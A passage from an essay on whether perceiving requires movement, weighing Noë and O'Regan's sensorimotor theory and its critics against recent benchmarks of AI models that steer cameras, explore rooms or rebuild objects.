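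It is hard to tell how much of PWM-WROP's rating came from the training, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with the untrained NVIDIA model. The test questions also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so PWM-WROP had already trained on thousands of versions of each event. And people rated how natural the videos looked and how well they matched the description, not just whether objects persisted. Still, the model apparently learned something about hidden objects from events that someone else had animated. It ranked first on scenes that a moving screen covers and third on the other two kinds of hidden-object question, but only eighth on collisions.

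### Outlining what is partly hidden

Completing a partly hidden object is a different problem, since the visible part gives clues about the rest. In *Real-VAS*, Hudson and Smith (2026) tested how well models can outline a whole object in real video when something covers part or all of it. They filmed or collected clips of an object in plain view, then pasted another moving object over it, so they knew exactly what was hidden. For objects inside containers, they used a container that fitted tightly and worked out the object's position from the container's movement.

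Each outline's score was the area it shared with the true outline divided by the total area the two covered. SAM2, a widely used program that outlines only what is visible, scored 0.621 over all frames, close to the 0.655 of the best model, Diffusion VAS. But on the hidden parts alone, SAM2 scored 0.066 and Diffusion VAS 0.262. As with IntPhys, the overall score mostly reflected performance on what was visible.

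When the object was completely hidden, Diffusion VAS scored 0.267, which is the overlap between two identical squares when one is shifted sideways by 58% of its width. Its outlines were often in roughly the right area but far from accurate. It did much better when something passed in front of the object (0.428) than when a container held it (0.066). The best score for a completely hidden object in a container was 0.108, from TCOW, an older model trained on artificial scenes with containers. Hudson and Smith found that training Diffusion VAS on 300 of their own clips improved it, including on a different dataset.

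A learner can also get information about hidden parts from unlabelled video, because what is hidden in one frame is often visible in another. Hudson and Smith describe an earlier method, SaVos, that learns to complete objects this way, without anyone drawing the hidden outlines. This is close to Gibson's principle of reversible occlusion, except that the learner depends on the video to bring the hidden part back into view.

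### The same data with and without acting

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) gave two learners identical data and let only one of them act, which none of these comparisons does. They modelled the experiment on Held and Hein's kittens, using two software agents that learned Atari games. The active agent played, and both agents learned from the records of its play in the same order. The agents had the same kind of network but different random starting values.

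The passive agent usually failed to learn to play well, except in the easiest games. On average, it preferred a different action from the active agent in more than 75% of situations. Giving the passive agent more training on the same records made it worse. Even a passive agent that began as an exact copy of a good player soon lost its skill when it kept learning from that player's games.

Each network estimates how good every action would be. The records mostly contain actions that the active agent favours, so the passive agent has little evidence about the others and sometimes rates them too highly. An agent that plays for itself tries these overrated actions, gets poor results and corrects its estimates. The gap between the two agents shrank considerably when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared at half.

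The passive agent's problem was in choosing actions, so this result supports Noë less than it seems to. Ostrovski and colleagues didn't test what the agent could recognise on the screen. If the kittens were like these agents, Prinz was right that the passive ones failed to connect what they saw with what to do. In another experiment, the two agents shared all the layers of their networks except the last, and the passive agent then played as well as the active one. That fits the same reading, but the shared layers had learned from active play, so it doesn't show that a passive agent would have developed them by itself.

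A similar experiment on hidden objects could be run with V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 whose predictor also receives a robot's actions. Xie and Alanwar didn't test it. If it tracked hidden balls no better than a version trained on the same video without actions, learning what actions do would seem to add little to object permanence.

Research on robots gives some evidence about what actions add to video. *EgoWAM* (2026) describes a robot that learns to put a cup on a saucer, partly from video of people doing such tasks. One version was trained on labels that recorded the people's actions. Another was trained without the labels to predict how points in the scene would move in three dimensions. The second version did better in all three kinds of test, and in unfamiliar scenes it succeeded 10% of the time, while the first never did. Combining the two methods made the predictions of motion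 more accurate, so knowing what someone did helps in predicting how the scene will change. But the learner gained this advantage from other people's actions, without making the movements itself.

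## Tests in which a model chooses what to look at

An engineer can connect a model trained on other people's pictures to a camera and let it decide what to look at before it answers a question. Testing whether this helps bears mainly on the version of the movement-now claim that requires a perceiver to control what reaches its senses. It doesn't show whether the model had to move in order to learn.

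### Why a second viewpoint helps

Engineers have argued for active looking since the 1980s. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ruzena Bajcsy's "active perception" and to work on "active vision" by John Aloimonos and two colleagues, both from 1988. Some problems, such as working out a surface's shape from its shading, have a unique solution only if the observer can control its sensors. In his 1991 work on "animate vision", Dana Ballard also argued that a system that can point its gaze needs to analyse only the part of the scene that matters at that moment.

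A ball 10 cm wide and 1 m away looks the same size as a ball 20 cm wide and 2 m away. If you step half a metre towards them, the image of the near ball roughly doubles in width, while the image of the far one grows by only a third. To work out the balls' sizes from this change, you have to know how far you moved, but you don't have to have chosen the step.

*Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (Li, Wang and Vasconcelos, 2026) makes the argument more generally. A viewer can answer a question about a room for certain only if the answer is the same in every room that would have looked identical so far. Each new view can rule out some of those rooms but can't add any. If 30% of the rooms that look the same from the door have a lamp behind the sofa, the best anyone can do from the door is to say that there is no lamp and be right 70% of the time, however clever they are.

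This proves that one view is sometimes not enough, but not that the viewer must choose the others. A photograph of the space behind the sofa, taken by someone else, would also show what is there. Choosing matters most when the useful view depends on what earlier views revealed and there are too many possible views to supply them all.

### Looking again at a flat picture

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published ActiveVision, a test with 17 tasks and five pictures for each. One task is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Another is to follow a tangled rope and list the labelled points along it. A program draws the shapes, which fixes the right answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photograph. Each picture contains too much detail for a short description (20 scattered dots, for example, form 190 pairs), so a viewer has to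 keep looking back at it.

Three people got 96.1% right on average and took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning first, it got 2.4%, the same as when Zhang and colleagues left the picture out. The models undercounted objects in crowded pictures, and when they had to trace a path, they usually went wrong within a step or two.

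Coding agents, which could write and run their own image-processing programs, did better, scoring 24.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 37.6% with GPT-5.5 and 50.6% with Claude Fable 5. They took 12 to 15 minutes per picture and often missed their programs' mistakes. In one maze, a program labelled a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the resulting route.

Newer models may do much better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 55 benchmarks, which do not include ActiveVision. It scored 96.0% on spatial reasoning in two dimensions, where people score 95.8%, and 89.6% on reasoning about three dimensions and multiple views, where people score 94.1%. We can't predict how it would do on ActiveVision from these scores, because Claude Fable 5 got 79.3% on the two-dimensional questions and still did badly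 on ActiveVision. But they are a reason not to treat 10.6% as the limit of current models.

ActiveVision tests repeated looking, not movement through space. A picture of a rope doesn't show the rope's far side, however often you look at it. Models without tools encode the picture once and can then only shift their attention among the resulting codes, so they receive nothing new when they look again and have no sensorimotor contingencies to use. Zhang and colleagues cite O'Regan and Noë's theory as the strongest form of the view that perception is active, and say that such views predict failure for a system that can't redirect its sensors. That prediction follows from the claim that perceiving requires moving at the time, which Noë doesn't hold.

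*ActiView*, a 2025 benchmark, comes a little closer to real looking, though its pictures are flat too. It restricts how much of a picture a model can see at once, so the model has to zoom or shift its view to find the answer. Tests on more than 30 models revealed large weaknesses.

### A robot with a movable camera

*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that can move a camera with the same model given fixed views. The models control one or two simulated robot arms in 14 kinds of task, such as putting a cube in a bowl. They aren't told where the objects are, and they have to say how many millimetres each arm should move. With the movable camera, a model sees one image at a time and can switch between set viewpoints around the gripper or adjust the camera slightly. With fixed views, it gets images from five set viewpoints at every step and can't ask for others.

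| Model | Tasks completed with five fixed views | Tasks completed with a movable camera |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.9% | 56.1% |
| Opus 5 | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| Doubao 2.1 | 5.4% | 15.0% |

Each percentage comes from 280 attempts, so chance can't explain the gaps. The active models also used some of their limited number of actions to move the camera, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

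Besides controlling the camera, however, the active models could get closer views than the fixed ones, and they didn't have to interpret five images at once. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause of the advantage open, but the results suggest that better views explain much of it. Without camera control, Qwen3.8-max's success at putting a cube in a bowl fell from 85% to 5%, but its success at grasping a single object, which the fixed views already showed well, fell far less. If control were valuable in itself, grasping should have fallen sharply too.

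One remedy is to record the views one copy of a model chooses and give them to a second copy, as experimenters have done with active and passive human viewers. This is difficult with a robot arm, because the second copy would move the arm differently and the recorded views would soon stop matching the scene.

VABench also measures success at handling things, which Noë distinguishes from seeing them. The three best models located the target object in every attempt that human judges checked, but they completed only slightly more than half of the tasks.

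### Rebuilding a whole object

In *3DHarnessBench*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to seeing whole objects. Seven models had to write a program that rebuilds a solid object, including its back. They worked from one view, from four views a quarter-turn apart, or with a camera they could move around the object. The table shows how closely the rebuilt shapes matched the originals, averaged over 100 objects, with 1 as a perfect match.

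| Model | One view | Four fixed views | Views it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 |
| Fable 5 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.832 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.823 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.819 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.691 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.495 | 0.577 | 0.482 |

Most of the models gained surprisingly little from seeing the other three sides in addition to a single view. They may already have guessed the back of a familiar kind of object fairly well, or they may have had trouble combining the views.

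Five models did better when they chose their own views than when they were given four fixed ones, and two did worse. For ten of the objects, Liu and colleagues gave those two models the views that Fable 5 had chosen. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.68 with its own views to 0.76, and MiniMax M3's rose from 0.37 to 0.49. A model can therefore do better when it is given good views than when it chooses poor ones. With the four fixed views, Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 0.76, and MiniMax M3 scored 0.62.

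Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why choosing views helps the stronger models. A model that steers the camera can tell roughly where each picture was taken, whereas a model given four fixed pictures has to work it out. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the camera's position for each of the four fixed views, its score on ten objects rose from 0.70 to 0.84. Choosing its own views had raised its score on the full set of objects by only 0.08. Ten objects are too few for a precise comparison, but the result is consistent with those for VGGT and for the people who adapted to prisms without moving.

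Models that look more don't always build better. In *BlenderWorld* (October 2026), a benchmark in which models build 3D scenes from reference material, GPT-6 Astra used its tools less often than Opus 5 but scored higher, 79.9 to 73.0.

### Turning the head

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in 360°*, tested whether models could use simulated head turns to search 360-degree photographs of real places, such as subway stations and supermarkets. The model sees only a narrow part of the photograph at a time. It must finish facing either a particular object or the way to a destination.

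Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models that Yu and colleagues hadn't trained, found 32.0% of the objects and 33.0% of the paths. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, found 14.8% of the objects and 6.4% of the paths before they trained it on these tasks, and 47.4% and 24.9% afterward. To find a path, a model had to face within 10 degrees of the right direction. A random guess would do that about 5.6% of the time, so the small model's initial 6.4% was barely better than chance.

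Yu and colleagues also gave one small model, Gemma-3-4B, the whole panorama at once, and found that it could do worse than when it turned its head. They conclude that active search is better, partly because it resembles the way people search. But they also mention that a flattened panorama stretches whatever is far above or below the horizon, so a sign 60 degrees up appears twice as wide as it should (1/cos 60° = 2), and models are trained on few such pictures. The experiment therefore can't show that choosing where to look was itself what helped. A fairer comparison would give the model the same undistorted views that it could have reached by turning.

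The test also never shows the backs of objects, because the camera turns on the spot and every view comes from the same point. Moving through a room is a harder test, and models have improved at it since. Rasheed and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated rooms where it had no map and saw only what was in front of it. It reached its goal in 78% of attempts, compared with 64% for Claude Fable 5. In one task that none of the other five models completed, GPT-6 Astra had to reach a pillow. When an obstacle blocked its way, it backed up and went around.

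### Learning to explore scanned rooms

Li and colleagues trained a model, Act3D, to explore three-dimensional scans of real rooms. It starts with one view and a question, such as what colour the bed is, and can move or turn up to 12 times before answering. A typical step moves it a metre forward or turns it 30 degrees. It has no body, and its camera can pass through the furniture.

Act3D averaged 53.2% correct across six sets of questions. The model it was built from, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 31.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which explored under the same rules, averaged 52.2%. The training helped most when the model needed to look around. On one set of questions, it added 0.6 points when the answer was easy to reach from the starting view and 16.3 points when finding it took the most exploring.

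The comparison with passive models is less one-sided. Ross3D, which is given its views, averaged 50.7% and beat Act3D on two of the six sets, by 8.6 and 13.6 points. Li and colleagues found that InternVL3.5-38B scored 47.6% with fixed views and 43.9% when it had to explore. It had not been trained to explore these rooms, and its poor choices of view apparently hurt its score more than being able to choose helped, as with the two weaker models that rebuilt objects.

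Act3D was first trained on 5,712 successful explorations by another model, GPT-5.4, which raised its average score from 31.2% to 48.6%. It then practised on its own, with rewards mainly for correct answers and for bringing the relevant object into view, and gained another 4.6 points. Most of its improvement therefore came from records of GPT-5.4's movements. The order of the stages may exaggerate this, because in a separate run a model that skipped the first stage improved from 28.9% to 41.4% on one set of questions through practice alone.

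## Whether a machine with sensorimotor knowledge would perceive

A model that controls a camera well enough to reconstruct the back of a chair may still not see the chair. Noë's know-how claim is that a perceiver must have sensorimotor knowledge, which leaves open whether everything with that knowledge perceives. In 2001, O'Regan and Noë described what else a machine would need to perceive. O'Regan later argued that engineers could build a robot that feels, while Noë now denies that computers do anything at all.

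### What a robot would need

The homing missile in O'Regan and Noë's 2001 article has a kind of mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, but they hold that mastery depends on what a system is for. If the missile were turned into a funfair ride, it would have to master different rules, because it would need to lunge and brake to scare its passengers. They also hold that a machine, like any perceiver, must use its mastery in thought and planning to be fully aware of what it sees.

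Several critics asked why any of this should feel like something. O'Regan and Noë replied by appealing to bodiliness (what you sense changes when you move) and grabbiness (a change in the thing grabs your attention). They use these two features to explain what seeing a book on the table is like:

- The experience is visual because the stimulation changes in the way that eye and head movements change it.
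- The book seems forcibly present because the slightest movement, yours or the book's, affects what you sense.
- The experience seems continuous because you find the book whenever you look, even if nothing in your brain goes on continuously.
- You can't fully describe the experience because you can use the laws that link your movements to your senses but can't state them, just as you can tie your shoelaces without being able to explain how.

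A robot could have sensorimotor knowledge, use it in planning, and have a body that gave it bodiliness and grabbiness. In their view, there would then be "something it is like" for the robot to perceive, and the robot would agree that there was.

Many of the models that steer cameras seem to lack grabbiness. They get a new image only after they act or ask for one, so if someone moved a cup while they were working out their next step, the change would not attract their attention. Engineers could fix this with continuous video and a way of interrupting the models, so the limitation is specific to current designs.

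O'Regan takes up the question again in *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot* (2006). He distinguishes access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action, from "raw feel". He thinks we can see how to build access consciousness into a robot, because it consists of abilities. Feel is harder because we don't know what we mean by the word, so he lists its main properties. Feels differ from one another, the differences have a structure (red is more like pink than like black), and feels have sensory presence. He explains each property by the laws that govern how we interact with things. The softness of a sponge, for example, consists in how it gives when you squeeze it and in your knowing that you are squeezing it. He sets out the approach at length in his 2011 book, *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*.

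Conscious Robots' *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, which summarises a talk O'Regan gave in 2010, credits his approach with virtually eliminating the "hard problem". This is David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Whether the approach does eliminate it depends on whether O'Regan's list is complete. Someone who thinks the list leaves out the way pain hurts will say that a robot could have everything on it and still not feel pain. O'Regan can fairly ask what is missing, but a person who can't describe it may still be right that the list is incomplete.

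### Block's laptop

Ned Block, in a commentary published with O'Regan and Noë's article, objects that the theory explains behaviour but not experience. He imagines someone who can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark and can control only a few movements, such as blinking. This person's sight would involve so few sensorimotor contingencies that you could program them into an ordinary laptop. If having those contingencies were enough for experience, the laptop would see what the person sees. Block thinks it is obvious that the person has some visual experience and the laptop has none.

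Block concludes that Noë's theory is a form of behaviourism, the view that two systems are mentally the same if they have the same capacities and dispositions to respond to inputs. Behaviourism has trouble with systems that respond alike but work differently. For example, one computer does sums in decimal, and another converts the numbers to binary, does the sum and converts the answer back. With suitable delays added, both give the same answers at the same speed. Block holds that experience also depends on what happens between input and output.

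O'Regan and Noë answer that experience depends on the perceiver's mastery of the contingencies, not just on the contingencies themselves. Someone who has just put on reversing goggles and someone who has adapted to them are subject to the same contingencies but see differently. The laptop stores some rules, but it has no body, so O'Regan and Noë find it hard to see how it could be familiar with the effects of bodily movement. It also can't think or attend to anything. Block's patient has other senses, and would feel a hot lamp coming closer as well as see it brighten. O'Regan and Noë say that a laptop with understanding and a body that worked somewhat like ours would probably be conscious.

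The goggles example doesn't fully answer Block, because a behaviourist could also tell the new wearer, who reaches the wrong way, from the adapted one, who doesn't. Elsewhere in the reply, O'Regan and Noë come close to the view Block attributes to them. They agree with functionalists that "it is the input/output relations that matter". Functionalists define mental states by what they do, not by what they are made of.

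A better answer is their remark that the brain must sort contingencies into categories and use the fact that those contingencies currently hold, as an AI system might. On that account, what happens between input and output matters, so the theory isn't behaviourist. But a computer could do this sorting too, and Block could then ask why that computer should have experiences.

### Sensorimotor chauvinism

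Clark and Toribio (2002), in *Sensorimotor chauvinism?*, think the theory may be both too generous and too strict. It seems too generous because a robot that plays ping-pong could meet its conditions, yet few people would say that the robot sees. Engineers had built ping-pong robots by 1988. Such a robot could use a camera, learn how its movements affect what it senses, and use this knowledge to win by a small margin.

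O'Regan and Noë reply that the robot is too simple. It has no language, concepts or intentions, and its sensorimotor mastery is crude compared with an animal's. They hold that a robot that engaged with the world in a thoughtful and adaptable way would have at least primitive visual experience. Part of this reply is out of date, because the models that now steer simulated bodies through rooms can plan a route and talk about it. A sceptic about these models can't cite a lack of language and has to point to their limited sensorimotor mastery or their lack of a real body.

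The charge of chauvinism is that the theory is too strict. If a creature's eyes jump slightly faster than ours, its sensorimotor contingencies differ a little from ours, so the theory seems to imply that things look different to it. Clark and Toribio see no reason to believe that every such difference changes how things look. They suspect that a contingency affects experience only if it feeds into memory, planning and reasoning.

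O'Regan and Noë answer that it depends on how finely you compare the two creatures. Using Bach-y-Rita's vibrating device counts as a way of seeing only if you compare it roughly with sight. Experiences are alike to the extent that the sensorimotor patterns are alike, and two creatures would have exactly the same experience only if their bodies matched in every relevant detail. Noë discussed the charge and the ping-pong robot again in *Understanding action in perception* (2007).

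This makes the theory less chauvinist, but O'Regan and Noë still hold that any relevant bodily difference brings some difference in experience. That claim is hard to test. It implies, for example, that the woman who looks around by moving her head, because she can't move her eyes, has a slightly different experience from other people, but nobody knows how to check. Clark and Toribio's suggestion fits her case more easily.

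The know-how claim places fewer requirements on the body. A robot with wheels and one camera might have the bodily skills that Noë thinks every perceiver needs and still not perceive as we do.

### Simulated bodies, steered cameras and cropped pictures

If artificial vision can be more or less like human sight, we can ask how close each kind of artificial viewer comes. Pak defines sensorimotor contingencies so that they apply to any agents that sense and move in similar ways, whether simulated or physical. In a good simulation, near things shift more than far ones as the agent moves, and the far side of a table comes into view as the agent walks around it. By Pak's definition, the agent has genuine sensorimotor contingencies even though the table is simulated.

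Existing simulations often leave out much of what happens when people move and look around. Act3D, the model that explores scans of real rooms, moves in large steps, so its images never show the edge of a sofa gradually uncovering what is behind it. It also passes through furniture, so nothing blocks its way. A camera that moved smoothly on a real robot arm would come closer to human sight.

A model that controls only which part of a picture it sees is much further from perceiving objects, on Noë's theory. If a small near ball and a large far one look the same size, stepping towards them shows which is nearer, because the near ball's image grows faster. Zooming in on a photograph of them enlarges both balls equally, so it can't show which is nearer. No crop can show the back of either ball. The model can learn that the picture slides left when it moves the crop to the right, much as an image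 shifts when the eye turns, but it can't learn the sensorimotor contingencies that distinguish a solid object from a picture of one.

O'Regan and Noë allow that shifts of attention, without any bodily movement, can take the place of action in recognising patterns. But they say that the sensory quality of an experience depends on movements of the body. So on their view, a model that controls how a photograph is cropped might recognise a ball in it without having the experience of seeing one.

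VGGT is a harder case because it learned how views change with position, but it learned this from cameras it didn't move. O'Regan and Noë can't dismiss this knowledge just because VGGT acquired it without moving, since evolution might give a newly hatched chick similar knowledge. But they can say that VGGT has no movements of its own for the knowledge to be about. Suppose an engineer let VGGT steer a camera without changing the network. Its knowledge might become sensorimotor immediately, or only with practice. If sensorimotor knowledge is a skill, as Noë says, it is more natural to think that VGGT would need practice, but that would make it harder to explain how a chick could see as soon as it hatches.

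### Noë's case against thinking machines

Noë gives different reasons for doubt in *Rage against the machine*, a 2024 essay in the online magazine Aeon. He writes that computers don't even compute, but are tools that people compute with, and that any intelligence associated with a calculator belongs to the people who use or invented it. He thinks scientists credit machines with minds because they have too limited a view of human minds, and he blames Alan Turing for this.

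Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players. Noë objects that a machine can take part only because the messages are typed. Text is made from a finite alphabet, which a programmer can specify exactly, whereas speech is a bodily activity more like dancing. Turing also treated games as sets of rules with a score, but for Noë they test the people who play them too. A child at a chess match, for example, may be sick with nerves.

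Noë thinks that human activity always includes resistance. Pianists have to adapt their hands and posture to the piano, and music comes out of their struggle with it. People in conversation question each other's words, and so change the language as they use it. Computers make moves in games that people invented, but they "don't have concerns of their own". He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who called irritability the germ of "having a world", and adds that without disturbance there would be no care and no consciousness.

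The essay is more about thinking than perceiving, but Noë wrote in his earlier summary that "thoughtless creatures could never be capable of sight". If that is true and no computer can think, then no computer can see, however much sensorimotor knowledge it has. The 2001 reply allowed that a robot could meet the conditions for experience, so Noë now seems much less willing to accept that a machine could perceive.

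A young chick sees objects and keeps track of hidden ones without questioning rules or inventing games, so resistance in that sense can't be a condition for perceiving. Irritability is a better candidate, since the chick can be cold, hungry or lost. For perception, the important part of Noë's argument is therefore that things matter to a perceiver. He says that computers serve our concerns and have none of their own. But something made for people's purposes can still have its own concerns. Sheepdogs do, even though people bred them to herd sheep.

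### A programme for enactive AI

Whether anything could matter to a machine is one of the questions that Rafiee and Sutton raise in their May 2026 proposal. They take four requirements from enactive theories and ask how far reinforcement learning meets them:

| Requirement | What it asks of a system | How far reinforcement learning meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | It keeps interacting with the world and learning from the results | Largely, because the agent gathers its own data |
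| Inseparable action and perception | It acts in order to perceive, and gets better at both together | Partly, because perceiving usually still comes before acting |
| Autonomy | It judges its own success by standards that arise from its own needs | Partly, because it judges its success but people set the reward |
| Embodiment | Its body shapes what it can perceive and what is relevant to it | Little, because engineers usually treat the body as a tool for carrying out decisions |

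On autonomy, they distinguish between whether a system can judge its own success and who sets the standard. A network that learns from labelled pictures can't tell whether its answer is right unless someone supplies the label. A control system can measure how far it is from a target, but people set the target. A reinforcement learner can judge whether a whole course of action turned out well, but again by someone else's standard. Curiosity rewards, like those of the robot arm that looked for surprises, rely less on goals set from outside, but an engineer still writes the formula for the reward.

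Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example from a 2024 paper by Mariel Goddu, Noë and Evan Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict green, yellow and red, but it has no other way to cope if the light breaks. An enactive system could find out what was wrong or stop the traffic. They call this a difference in kind, not in accuracy. The example is less clear as a test of current machines. GPT-6 Astra found its way around an obstacle in a simulated room, so at least some systems not designed on enactive principles can cope when things go wrong.

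Rafiee and Sutton compare how such systems are organised, but don't claim that a system meeting all four requirements would be conscious. They also leave open how to apply the requirements. For an artificial agent, maintaining itself might mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills sharp. They ask whether a software agent that uses tools has a body in the relevant sense. A battery seems a weak source of concerns, because a robot that runs out of power can be recharged and start again unchanged, whereas a chick that starves can't be revived.

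### Embodiment as one indicator among several

In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derive indicators from neuroscientific theories of consciousness, without trying to settle which theory is right. They use these indicators to adjust their estimate of how likely it is that a given system is conscious. One indicator, which they call embodiment, is that a system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. This is close to what O'Regan and Noë mean by sensorimotor knowledge, but Butlin, Long and colleagues treat it as only one indicator among several, and a system could have it without being conscious.

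How much this indicator should count depends on how often systems that aren't conscious have it. If you think there is a 10% chance that a robot is conscious, and the indicator is three times as common among conscious systems as among others, learning that the robot has it should raise the chance to 25% (the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9). But Maye and Engel's robot controllers seem to have the indicator, since they choose actions by their likely results. If systems that simple have it, it may be only slightly more common among conscious systems than among others, and finding it should barely change the chance.

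Looking for indicators of consciousness in a machine is most useful for theories on which the right computations are enough for consciousness, because researchers can check whether a system performs them. Noë's essay implies that a computer lacks concerns of its own, and no indicator of how well it models its own movements would show that it had any.
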